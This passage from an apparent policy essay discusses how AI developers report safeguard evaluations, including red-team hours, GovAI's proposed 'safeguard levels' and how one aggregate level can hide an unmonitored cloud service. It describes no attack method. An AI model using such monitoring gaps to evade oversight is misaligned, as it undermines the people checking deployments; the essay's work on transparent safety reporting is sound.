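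Leaving the numbers out would be worse, because "low risk" could cover the whole range from 11% to 81% and beyond. Broad categories are a good compromise. UL has only a few time ratings for safes, and the sunscreen rule allows only two times for water resistance. In 2011 the FDA proposed labelling every sunscreen above SPF 50 as "50+", because it said it lacked adequate data that higher values gave more protection. A developer whose testers gave up after 60 hours can likewise report "more than 60 hours" without extrapolating to a thousand.

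The GovAI report suggests combining results into "safeguard levels" that would indicate whether a deployment is adequate against different kinds of attacker. Officials could easily write such levels into rules. But if the classifier is excellent, a single level could hide the fact that a cloud service is unmonitored, much as an average refusal rate hides a weak category. Developers should therefore publish the rows along with the level.

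Some entries should stay in words rather than numbers. Tern 2's developer has no data on how many people will try to misuse the model, so a figure such as "0.3 attempts a year" would mostly reflect the guess of whoever made it up. It is more accurate to write that nobody knows how many people will try.
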